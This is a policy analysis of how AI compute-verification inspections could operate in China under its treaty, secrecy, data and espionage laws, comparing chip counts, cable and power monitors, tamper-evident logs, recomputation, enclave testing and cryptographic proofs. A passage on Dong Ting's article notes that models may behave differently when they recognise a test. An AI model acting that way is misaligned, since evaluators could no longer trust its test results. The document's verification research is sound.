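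The 2022 end-use policy is the main evidence that penalties work, because it is the only case in which Washington increased the penalty for refusal and changed nothing else in the arrangement. The audit agreement of the same year supports the same conclusion, as does the prison-labor case by opposite example. Penalties have less effect on a company with something serious to hide. Some drugmakers have turned inspectors away despite the risk of losing the American market, and a developer in the middle of a forbidden training run might also prefer the penalty to the inspection.

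It is much harder to tell whether advance notice or the presence of Chinese officials makes a difference, because nearly every visit had both. Visits with an official in the room had both good and bad outcomes. Beijing would probably insist on escorts for AI inspectors, and these cases give no strong reason to refuse them. Only the FDA has tried surprise visits, and it has published too little about those in China for anyone to judge them.

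Two other lessons rest on a single case each. Xinjiang is the only example of China running foreign instruments and sharing the results, and it succeeded because the two sides had a common enemy. The refusal to hand over raw data in Wuhan may reflect the politics of the pandemic more than Chinese practice in general, since American audit inspectors obtained full working papers the following year. The inspectors had secured the right to keep copies before they began, while the WHO team was still asking for the patient records after it arrived.

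## Can a treaty override these laws, and who in Beijing would have to agree?

China let in American audit inspectors in 2022 without amending a statute, because its Securities Law already allowed its securities regulator to cooperate with foreign counterparts. AI inspections would involve many more agencies, and a memorandum from one ministry would not bind the army or protect an engineer from prosecution. A treaty would have more authority, but Chinese law has no general rule that treaties override statutes.

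### How China makes an international agreement

China's 1990 law on concluding treaties allows agreements in the name of the People's Republic, its government or a single government department. A department can sign an agreement about its own work without outside approval and only has to register it with the foreign ministry afterward. If the agreement raises a major question or affects another department's powers, the State Council must decide. The same law covers agreements with international organizations, so an agreement with a multinational inspectorate would also go through these steps.

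The industry ministry could therefore sign a memorandum on counting chips in the data centers it licenses, but it could not promise on its own that the MSS would leave the inspectors alone. The State Council's approval would make that promise firmer, because the MSS is one of its ministries. But the army answers to the Central Military Commission, which is not part of the State Council. *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China* (Xinhua, 2023, official English text), in force since July 2023, puts the commission in charge of international military cooperation. Inspectors would have a legal claim to enter an army site only with the commission's consent or under an agreement that the legislature had ratified.

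The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which legislates between the full congress's annual sessions, decides whether China ratifies a treaty. China needs its approval for political treaties, treaties that differ from Chinese law, and any agreement whose parties choose to require ratification. An agreement that exempted inspectors from the Data Security Law would need approval because it would differ from Chinese law. Negotiators could avoid ratification by dropping the exemption and having inspections follow Chinese law, as in the 1994 prison-labor statement.

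The State Council does not always send important agreements to the legislature. According to Cai, in *Chinese Foreign Relations Law*, it has itself approved many tax and investment agreements that should have counted as important. American negotiators could prevent this by writing a ratification requirement into the treaty. Once ratified, the treaty would also be published in the Standing Committee's bulletin, where a data center manager could read what inspectors were entitled to see.

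Under regulations in force since January 2023, officials must report treaties that affect vital national interests, including security, to the Communist Party's Central Committee before concluding them, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022). Ministry lawyers must review the text before signature and consult the Ministry of Justice if they find a conflict with Chinese law. The conflict with the secrecy and data laws should therefore come up before China signs, and American negotiators could ask how Beijing planned to resolve it.

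Local governments cannot make treaties without special authority, according to China Justice Observer's *Administrative Measures for the Conclusion of Treaties (2022)* (2022), so Inner Mongolia could not admit inspectors to Horinger on its own. If a treaty involves foreign affairs and defense, the State Council notifies Hong Kong and Macau that it applies there. An AI agreement of that kind could cover a reading room in Hong Kong without separate talks with the city.

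### Would a ratified treaty prevail over a statute?

China's constitution does not specify whether treaties rank above statutes. The Foreign Relations Law requires China to carry out its treaty obligations in good faith and forbids treaties that conflict with the constitution. Mo (2025), in *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China*, writes that this is the first Chinese statute to explicitly rank the constitution above treaties, and argues that this gives the Standing Committee a new basis for reviewing treaties.

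An opponent of inspections might use that review to object, because the constitution obliges citizens to keep state secrets. The objection would be weak, since the State Secrets Law has long allowed approved disclosures to foreigners. In a research opinion on the draft Foreign Relations Law, the legislature's constitution office also reported that none of the more than 500 conventions and 20,000 bilateral treaties China had joined since 1949 was known to violate the constitution. The office gave no general rule for how treaties apply inside China and referred to established practice.

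Article 31 of the Foreign Relations Law is a bigger obstacle. It requires the state to take "due measures" to implement treaties, but implementation must not undermine sovereignty, national security or public interests. An official who wanted to withhold a compute log could cite that exception. Tang, in *Introductory Note to Foreign Relations Law of the People's Republic of China*, warned that the law's broad wording could cause uncertainty and recommended official guidance on its key provisions. The Standing Committee could provide that guidance by formally interpreting the law to mean that access on the treaty's terms does not harm national security. Such an interpretation would have the same force as a statute.

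Chinese courts do give treaties priority over domestic law in one area, civil and commercial cases with a foreign element. Until 2021, a civil statute let treaties prevail over conflicting Chinese law in civil matters, but the Civil Code that replaced it has no such rule. The Supreme People's Court filled the gap in January 2024 (Du and Yang, 2024, *Promulgation of the Interpretation of the Supreme People's Court*). Judges now apply the treaty in these cases unless doing so would harm China's sovereignty, security or public interests. The rule does not cover criminal or administrative cases, so it would not help an engineer on trial for providing state secrets or a company appealing a CAC fine.

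A few statutes also have exceptions for treaties in their fields. China's 1986 regulations on diplomatic privileges have one, so an inspector could rely on a treaty for her immunity. The company that gave her a log would have less protection, because the ban in Article 36 of the Data Security Law has no such exception. Its lawyers could reasonably argue that a ratified treaty has the same rank as a statute, because the Standing Committee approves both, and that the newer or more specific rule should apply. But few engineers would risk prison by relying on that argument.

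Under international law, China could not use its own statutes to justify breaking a treaty. If it broke one, the United States would have a valid complaint against China, but the engineer would still have no defense in a Chinese court.

### Legal routes to an exception

China could make inspections lawful in several ways, which the table lists from strongest to weakest.

| Route | Who decides | What it could fix | What it would leave open |
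|---|---|---|---|
| Implementing statute | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | A duty to admit inspectors, an exemption from the espionage law, protection for staff who answer | Possibly years of drafting |
| Standing Committee decision | The Standing Committee | Suspension of named provisions at named sites for a set time | What happens when it expires |
| State Council regulations | The State Council | An approving ministry, deadlines, standing approval for listed records | Conflicts with statutes; military sites |
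| One-off approval | The ministry or secrecy office concerned | One disclosure or visit | Follow-up questions and anything else outside the approval |
| Declassification | The body that classified the item, or its superior | The secrecy of that item | The data laws and the espionage law |

The legislature has no such statute on its agenda. The Standing Committee's legislative plan for 2026 lists 34 bills, none of which would amend the State Secrets Law, the Data Security Law or the Counter-Espionage Law. AI legislation and a revision of the exit-entry law appear only among projects for research and drafting. But the plan leaves room for extra bills on national security and foreign affairs, so the leadership could add one quickly.

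A Standing Committee decision would suit a trial period better. The committee can suspend parts of a law in particular places for a limited time to test a reform. Under one such decision, lawyers from Hong Kong and Macau can practice in nine mainland cities. In September 2023, the committee extended that trial to October 2026. A similar decision could suspend Article 36 and the export-clearance rules at, say, twenty data centers for three years. It would need a clause permanently protecting staff for answers they gave during the trial, or they might hesitate to say anything in its final months.

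State Council regulations rank below laws, but one could still give standing approval for disclosing listed records, because most of the secrecy and data rules forbid only disclosure without approval and leave much of the approval procedure to other rules. An engineer who handed over those records would then be acting lawfully, and the Criminal Law punishes only people who provide secrets "unlawfully". However, the State Council could not write an exemption into the Counter-Espionage Law, and it would have to issue the regulation jointly with the Central Military Commission to cover army sites.

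For a mild agreement limited to commercial sites, such a regulation and a declaration that chip counts there are not secret would probably be enough. Challenge inspections would need at least a Standing Committee decision, because nobody can list in advance everything inspectors might come across at a suspected site.

### Who would have a say

Chinese diplomats could negotiate an agreement but could not order other agencies to carry it out. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 briefing on the US-China AI dialogue, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, where political power lies with agencies that lack the skills to test advanced models, not with the people who have them. In China, the foreign ministry lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the regulators, the police or the army.

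The table combines the briefing's account with the legal powers of each body.

| Body | What it could grant or block | Who stands above it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry | Negotiations and treaty formalities | The State Council and the Party's foreign affairs leadership |
| CAC | Export of important data | The Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission |
| Industry ministry | Access to the data centers it licenses; hosting of inspectors | The State Council, through Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing |
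| MSS | Entry, instruments, exit bans and espionage cases | The State Council and the Party's security leadership |
| Secrecy administration | Rulings on doubtful secrets | The Party's central secrecy leadership |
| Army | Military sites, data and computing jobs | The Central Military Commission |
| Party leadership | The agreement itself, and disputes among all the others | Nobody |

Each agency could hold up an inspection for its own reasons. The industry ministry might welcome a chip count that the MSS thought would help American intelligence. The Ministry of Commerce would handle any technology export license, but according to the briefing, the state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, can step in above it in sensitive cases. The army also follows commercial AI through its own network, with teams in cities such as Chongqing, Xi'an and Shenzhen, so it may have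 an interest in data centers that look purely commercial to an outsider.

Xi Jinping is the only person with authority over every body in the table, since he leads the Party and chairs the Central Military Commission. Cai Qi, his chief of staff, would be an important ally or opponent. He holds positions in both the national security and cyberspace commissions, and the CAC's warnings about AI are likely to reach the top leadership through him. He Lifeng, the vice-premier who handles trade talks with Washington, would also have a say, but the MSS does not answer to him.

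The China AI Safety and Development Association could not authorize access. It is a network of universities and research institutes that presents itself as China's counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, found that it mainly represents China abroad, does not itself test models and has an unclear relationship with the government. Its experts could help write an inspection checklist but could not promise that the MSS would respect it.

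The American side has a similar problem. Treasury leads the dialogue with China, while the Commerce Department's AI testing center has the expertise but no power over companies. Asia Society expects that without agencies able to follow through, a summit endorsement will produce "a channel rather than a process". That happened with the first US-China dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, which was run by diplomats and White House staff and did not continue under the next US president.

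### Are the laws a real barrier if the leadership agrees?

One view is that these laws hardly matter, because the leaders who sign an agreement can also authorize whatever it requires. Cai gives this view some support by describing a system in which the executive dominates foreign relations and officials routinely justify their actions by political expediency. He quotes Deng Xiaoping's boast from around 1987 that central decisions are "promptly implemented without interference from any other quarters". If that is right, a negotiator should focus on what Beijing wants in return and let Chinese lawyers deal with the statutes.

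The opposite view is that vague offenses and personal liability will make local officials and companies refuse, whatever Beijing has signed. Secrecy regulations from China's State Council (2024) make the head of each organization responsible for its secrecy work overall, and each employee directly responsible for secrecy in their own job. A data center manager in Guizhou may never have seen the agreement. He gains nothing personally from a successful inspection and could go to prison over a bad one, so it is safer for him to refuse or to ask for one more approval.

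No well-documented case quite shows a local manager refusing a visit on secrecy grounds after Beijing had clearly approved it. Such cases should exist if fear of the law were the main obstacle. The nearest is the refusal of Ernst & Young's mainland affiliate to give its audit papers to the CSRC, but that was a dispute over jurisdiction. In another partial example, mentioned by Asia Society, officials who tried to list the data that large technology companies hold reportedly met resistance, but it came from companies protecting valuable assets rather than from employees afraid of prison.

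Better evidence supports the view that the leadership's wishes decide whether foreign inspectors get access. American auditors got the papers they sought within months of Beijing changing its policy, and export-control checks resumed within weeks of a new American penalty. Chemical inspectors have made more than 700 visits under rules that contain no exemption from the secrecy laws.

But officials had prepared for and attended nearly all of these visits, so the manager could leave decisions to someone from a ministry. His fear would matter most when an inspector asked an unexpected question or arrived at short notice, and China's record includes very few such cases. One was the 1992 dispute at Xichang, where the site commander stopped an American monitor even though Beijing had agreed to the monitors' presence.

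The first view is therefore mostly right about whether inspectors would be admitted, and the second is more plausible about how much they would learn inside. Deng's account also omits that a decision in Beijing protects the manager in Guizhou only if he receives it in a form he can show to the local state security office. Negotiators should ask for a written instruction as well as the treaty, and could test the instruction by having inspectors ask a few unscripted questions during a trial visit.

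### How easily could Beijing withdraw permission?

China's leaders can close a site to inspectors by political decision, just as they can open one. A ratified treaty offers some formal protection, because the 1990 law requires China to leave an agreement by the same procedure it used to enter. The Standing Committee would have to vote to withdraw from a treaty it had ratified, while a ministry could presumably end its own memorandum without the legislature's approval.

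The protection is modest because the Standing Committee usually meets about every two months and would be unlikely to resist the Party leadership. Beijing would also have little need to withdraw formally, since it could delay visas, classify next month's logs or stop scheduling visits, as it did with American export-control checks.

Blocking cooperation requires fewer approvals than allowing it. The Justice Ministry issued its order in the Nuctech case within six weeks of the underlying regulation taking effect, acting with the Ministry of Commerce and other agencies, according to China Justice Observer. The law firm CMS describes much the same procedure for the ministry's second order in August. Neither order needed a vote in the legislature. Beijing could use the same regulation against inspections it had agreed to by accusing the inspectors of exceeding their mandate. Article 33 of the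 Foreign Relations Law also allows countermeasures against foreign acts that break international law and endanger China's security, and makes the government's decisions on those countermeasures final.

The legal routes differ in how well they would protect access if Beijing changed its mind. If it stopped granting one-off approvals, inspectors would have nothing to appeal to. Repealing a regulation or statute would at least be public, so other governments could respond. Declassification is the hardest step to undo for information already released, but it gives inspectors no right to later records.

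An agreement could require several months' notice of withdrawal and keep inspections going until the notice period ends. If inspections stopped sooner, the notice would be of little use, since a large cluster could pass the training limit in the Scher draft within days. The agreement should also protect Chinese staff after it ends. Otherwise, an engineer who lawfully answered questions in 2028 would have to worry about being prosecuted for those answers in 2031.

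## Which inspection methods would expose fewer secrets?

An inspector who never sees a secret cannot leak it and needs fewer of the legal exceptions that Beijing could later withdraw. Several methods would reveal less than a copied log does, and some would let only a one-word result leave China. Governments could now use the simplest methods, which are covering equipment and counting chips, but the most protective ones still work only on a small scale.

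### Looking at the hardware

An escorted visit modeled on managed access in weapons treaties needs no new technology. The operator covers screens, customer labels and anything else the inspectors have no reason to see. An inspector can then confirm that the building is a data center of roughly the declared size, and she leaves with only her notes. Covering things does not help if the site's location or purpose is itself a state secret, and the Counter-Espionage Law still applies to the questions she asks during the visit.

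An inspector can check an operator's chip count without reading every label. If the operator declares 10,000 chips and 1 percent of them are missing or fake, a random sample of 300 declared chips has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the missing or fake ones. The inspector needs the serial numbers because the operator could otherwise show the same chips at two sites. But a list of serial numbers could also help American officials trace smuggled chips, so Beijing would want to keep it in China.

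The operator could instead export a digital fingerprint of each serial number, the kind of short code used to check whether a program has been altered. A plain fingerprint would give little protection, because a thirteen-digit serial number has only ten trillion possible values. A good graphics card can compute fingerprints for all of them in under twenty minutes, so a foreign agency could work out the originals. Mixing a long secret number into each calculation prevents this. If an approved device used the same secret number at every Chinese site, a chip that appeared twice would still produce the same fingerprint twice. But the inspectorate would also learn how many chips there were, and the national total might be a state secret.

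Sealed cameras can keep the chip count accurate between visits, but they cannot show what the chips are computing. They photograph the doors and racks and store the pictures on site, where inspectors later review them with a Chinese official. One reason to keep the pictures on site is that any showing staff would be personal information. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that governments could introduce physical inspections immediately if they allowed access, with cameras to check that declared chips were not moved.

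### Instruments on the cables

Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange updates to its weights, which takes much faster connections than answering users' questions does. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything else. The slow links could carry text but not the updates for a large training run. An inspector would only have to check the cabling, so this may be the least revealing way to enforce a training limit. However, the site could not run large permitted jobs either.

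*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for the cables between a cluster and the outside world. It would send inspectors a fingerprint of every message, while the operator kept the messages. Inspectors could later pick fingerprints at random, and the operator would load the matching messages into a secure cluster, which would repeat the computation and check the outputs. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one false record. Glass splitters would give each side a copy of the same light signal, so the operator could confirm that inspectors received only fingerprints.

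This monitor would make it hard to get the results of a secret training run out of the building, but it would not detect the run directly. It is still a design, though Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in only a few months. Because it is a foreign device that copies traffic, it would need MSS approval and the operator's written permission.

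A sensor clamped around a power cable is less intrusive because it reads no messages. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current drawn by one Nvidia H200 for 23.4 hours. He fitted a detector only to recordings of permitted work, so it did not need examples of cheating. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained training, even when he disguised the training in five ways. When he ran it continuously, it caught all 188 hidden bursts of training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in almost nine hours.

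Those results come from a single chip and a model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the leading models. The method also depends on honest reference recordings. Adding about ninety seconds of training to a half-hour recording made the detector miss one of the disguised runs. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording closely, so they would need more access at the start in exchange for less later. Power readings are also a poor measure of how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that these readings limit hidden computing only weakly unless inspectors can also re-run the declared work.

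### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a fingerprint of the entry before it. The operator sends the inspectorate the latest fingerprint every night. If the operator changes an old entry, all the later fingerprints change and no longer match the ones it sent. The inspectors cannot learn anything about customers or jobs from the fingerprints.

The software for this is mature, and the legal burden is small. A fingerprint still counts as data under the Data Security Law, but one standing approval could cover the whole nightly series. However, an operator can still enter a false job. The fingerprints show only that the operator has not changed the entry since, so inspectors need another way to check whether it was true.

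### Re-running a sample of the work

Developers regularly save copies of a model during training. An inspector could pick two consecutive copies and have a trusted machine repeat the training from the earlier one, using the same data, to check whether it produces the later one. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a version that re-runs one block of the model's layers for a few steps. The machine first checks the saved files against recorded fingerprints. It then compares the recalculated numbers with the originals, allowing a small tolerance, and reports only a pass or a fail.

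The weights and training data would stay in China, so the company should not need a technology export license or a data-export clearance for them. If the job itself was secret, the company would still need approval to put the files on a machine that foreigners helped build.

Both sides have to trust that machine, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative think a system for extremely sensitive computations could take a few years of intense effort. Work has begun, however, and *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects. Amodo's own pilot combines network monitors and recomputation on a rack of H200s. At a testbed at the startup Lucid Computing, a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes both failures and successes.

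### Testing a model in a jointly controlled room

A government may want to test a foreign model without revealing its questions, while the developer wants to protect the model's weights. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) describes a test that kept both private, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and safety questions from outside organizations, including Singapore's AI safety institute. The test used an enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts its working memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it.

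The enclave first produced a signed fingerprint of the software it was running. Each side checked this against the software it had agreed to, then sent its own material over an encrypted connection. The enclave ran only code that both had approved, returned overall scores to the evaluator and shut down. Either side could redact parts of its code, because the enclave restricted those parts to a list of functions that could not send data out.

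The arrangement protects both sides unless the chip maker and the computer's owner work together against one of them. Google and its evaluators could reasonably assume that this would not happen. China could not easily assume the same about Nvidia, which has to obey American law, and American inspectors would have the same doubt about Huawei. Scher and Thiergart also questioned whether existing chips were secure enough against well-resourced states.

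A room without outside connections would solve part of the problem, because a chip with a back door could not send the weights abroad. The two governments could jointly control access to the room, and everything that entered it could stay in China. Only the test score would then need clearance for export, though the score itself might be secret if the model belonged to a ministry or the army.

The same room could hold an AI system that reviews a developer's code. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that the system might report only findings about compliance, for example that a program contains a new training method. The paper warns that inspectors would need to know that the system is competent and that nobody can trick it.

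### Proofs that reveal one fact

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic technique that lets a developer show that a statement about a computation is true without revealing the data behind it. The developer sends a small file that anyone can check mathematically. Unlike an enclave, this does not require trusting a chip maker.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses such proofs to audit finished models. The developer first commits to a fixed set of weights by publishing a kind of fingerprint of them. The auditor then chooses the test questions, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit them, and the proof shows how the committed model scored. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main calculations took 131 seconds and checking them took less than half a second.

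That proof does not show how much computing went into the training, and proving the training itself is much slower. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) takes about a thousand times as long as the step. At that rate, a cluster that trained a model for twelve days would need more than thirty years to prove the training. Even then, the proof could not rule out an undeclared run.

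### The methods compared

The table assumes that inspectors analyze any detailed records inside China. The legal entries are inferences from the general rules, because China has not published a ruling on any of these methods for AI.

| Method | What leaves China | What a foreigner sees | Chinese laws that still matter most | Maturity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escorted visit with covers | Notes and a finding | Halls and covered equipment | State Secrets Law; Counter-Espionage Law | In use for chemical inspections |
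| Chip count by serial number | A total, perhaps with fingerprints | Chips and labels | State Secrets Law; Data Security Law | Ready |
| Sealed cameras | A finding about movements | Pictures, on site | Counter-Espionage Law; Personal Information Protection Law | Ready |
| Network monitor | Fingerprints of messages | Cables and fingerprints | Cybersecurity Law; Counter-Espionage Law; Data Security Law | Design, with related pilots |
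| Current sensor | An alarm or finding | Current readings | Counter-Espionage Law; Data Security Law | Tested on one chip |
| Tamper-evident log | A nightly fingerprint | No job details | Data Security Law | Ready, but needs a check on false entries |
| Re-running samples | Pass or fail | The machine and its result | Data Security Law; State Secrets Law for secret jobs | Pilots |
| Model test in a joint room | Scores | Scores | Data Security Law; State Secrets Law for government models | Commercial pilot, not yet between rival states |
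| Cryptographic proof | The proof and one fact | One fact | Data Security Law | Practical for some model tests, too slow for large training runs |

Most of the methods that would expose the fewest secrets are also the least developed. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern among methods in general. They expect that operators could get around chip features and external devices until engineers make substantial progress, while interviews and whistleblower programs need little preparation. But in China, those two methods are the most dangerous for the staff who take part.

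### Checking one cluster for an oversized training run

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, and inspectors want to check whether a Chinese cluster of 1,000 H100s complied over 30 days. The cluster has 720,000 chip-hours available in that time, and a run at full speed would reach the limit after about 281,000.

The obvious method is to copy the compute log. The inspector adds up the chip-hours for each training job and finds that the largest used 400 chips for twenty days, or 192,000 chip-hours, which is well below the limit. The log leaves 14,400 chip-hours unexplained, 2 percent of the total. That is too few for a forbidden run in one month, but twenty such clusters would have enough unexplained time if their operators could combine it.

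This takes only simple arithmetic, but it exposes every customer's jobs. The company might also need a secrecy ruling, an export clearance and approval under Article 36, which together could take months. Even then, the operator could have disguised a training run as ordinary work or split it into several jobs, each continuing from the previous job's weights.

An alternative would combine several of the methods above and export only a yes or no:

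1. Before the month starts, both governments approve a short program that answers one question: did the cluster stay within the limit? The program adds together any jobs that continue from one another's weights, and it answers no if more than 2 percent of the chip-hours are unexplained.
2. Every night, the operator gives the inspectors fingerprints of its log and of the files it will need for re-running jobs.
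3. At the end of the month, the operator loads the log and files onto a machine in a sealed room at the site. The machine checks them against the nightly fingerprints.
4. The two sides jointly draw 200 chip-hours at random, and the machine re-runs that work. If 2 percent of the declared hours were false, the sample would have a 98 percent chance of including at least one.
5. The screen shows yes or no. Both sides sign a record of the answer, and the machine stays in China.

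Re-running 200 chip-hours would occupy an eight-chip server for about 25 hours. A large model would not fit on one such server, so the server would have to be much bigger or check the model in blocks. The calculation also assumes that re-running a false entry always exposes it, but engineers have not yet shown that this would hold against a determined government. A "no" result could come from a damaged file, so it should lead to a closer inspection before anyone alleges a violation.

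The question has to stay fixed. If inspectors could keep changing the limit, ten answers could narrow the size of the largest run to about a thousandth of the possible range. Chinese officials would have good reason to allow only one question a month.

Even a yes-or-no answer may legally count as data, especially if a machine in China stores it instead of the inspector writing it down. At an army site, the answer could be a state secret because it would reveal something about the army's AI work, and officials would be most tempted to classify a no. China would therefore have to approve the release of either answer before the machine ran, and the agreement could treat a missing answer as a no.

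### Support from Chinese researchers

Some of the work on these methods comes from China. Xia and colleagues are at Shenzhen University, and Liang's co-authors include researchers at Peking University and a subsidiary of China Telecom. Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University, makes the political case for such methods in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026). Dong argues that China and the United States should not wait for trust before they cooperate, and should build technical checks that make trust less necessary, as arms controllers did in the Cold War.

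She proposes tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did, and does not want the developer alone to hold them. She writes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. This is true of narrow facts, such as a test score, but given the overhead that Xia and colleagues measured, proving a whole large training run is not yet feasible.

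Dong also acknowledges that models change quickly and may behave differently when they recognize a test, so she thinks verification has to be continuous and jointly designed. She objects to evaluation systems built around the closed models of American companies, which Beijing cannot separate from those companies' interests. Her article does not commit the Chinese government to anything or discuss how the secrecy laws would apply.

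In November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published the paper by Shih and eleven co-authors, including Song Yuxin, Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong as well as Western specialists such as Jeffrey Ding. It describes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. Visits and audits would presumably belong to the first, cryptographic proofs to the second, and monitors built into chips or data centers to the third. If so, the proof-based approach would conflict least with Chinese secrecy law, and the infrastructure-based one would provoke the most fear of foreign spying equipment.

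Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing that involves public authorities and companies. They also discuss how the two countries could develop mechanisms that both would trust. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, likewise considered verification one of the more suitable subjects for joint research. Joint development would also have a legal advantage, because Chinese agencies could examine a device before being asked to approve it for a sensitive site.

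### Foreign devices and the H20 dispute

Beijing has already called an American chip a security risk. On July 31, 2025, the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors (hidden means of access or control) in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market under American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in advanced chips, and claims that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches, and the CAC does not appear to have published evidence of any. Beijing also wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, so security may not have been its only motive.

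The dispute is a bad sign for verification features inside chips. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that could prove their location by how quickly they respond to distant servers, which would spare inspectors many visits. This location check is close to the feature the CAC complained about. Another proposal is a separate processor in a tamper-proof case that records how much computing a chip does and destroys its secret keys if anyone opens the case. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that no prototype exists. Chinese officials might well see such a device as a kill switch.

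Inspecting the hardware beforehand would not guarantee that it is trustworthy. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey which concluded that no single technique can rule out tampering by a highly capable adversary during a chip's design or manufacture. Their monitor does not need a processor that both sides trust. To re-run jobs, the governments could put an American-made and a Chinese-made machine in the same sealed room and require their answers to match. A back door in one machine could still falsify its result, but the mismatch would show that something was wrong.

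### Sites that nobody has declared

None of these devices can monitor a building that inspectors do not know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that as the computing needed for a violation shrinks, finding hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail. Satellites can reliably spot data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would draw about 1.4 megawatts, and at half speed it could pass the 10<sup>24</sup> limit in a little over three weeks.

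Inspectors would still have to visit suspected sites, with all the legal risks of a challenge inspection. The yes-or-no method would not work there, because an undeclared site would have no nightly fingerprints to check. But inspectors might only need to count chips. Under the Scher draft's sixteen-chip limit for unmonitored sites, an inspector could stop at the seventeenth H100 and would not need to read a log or turn on a screen.
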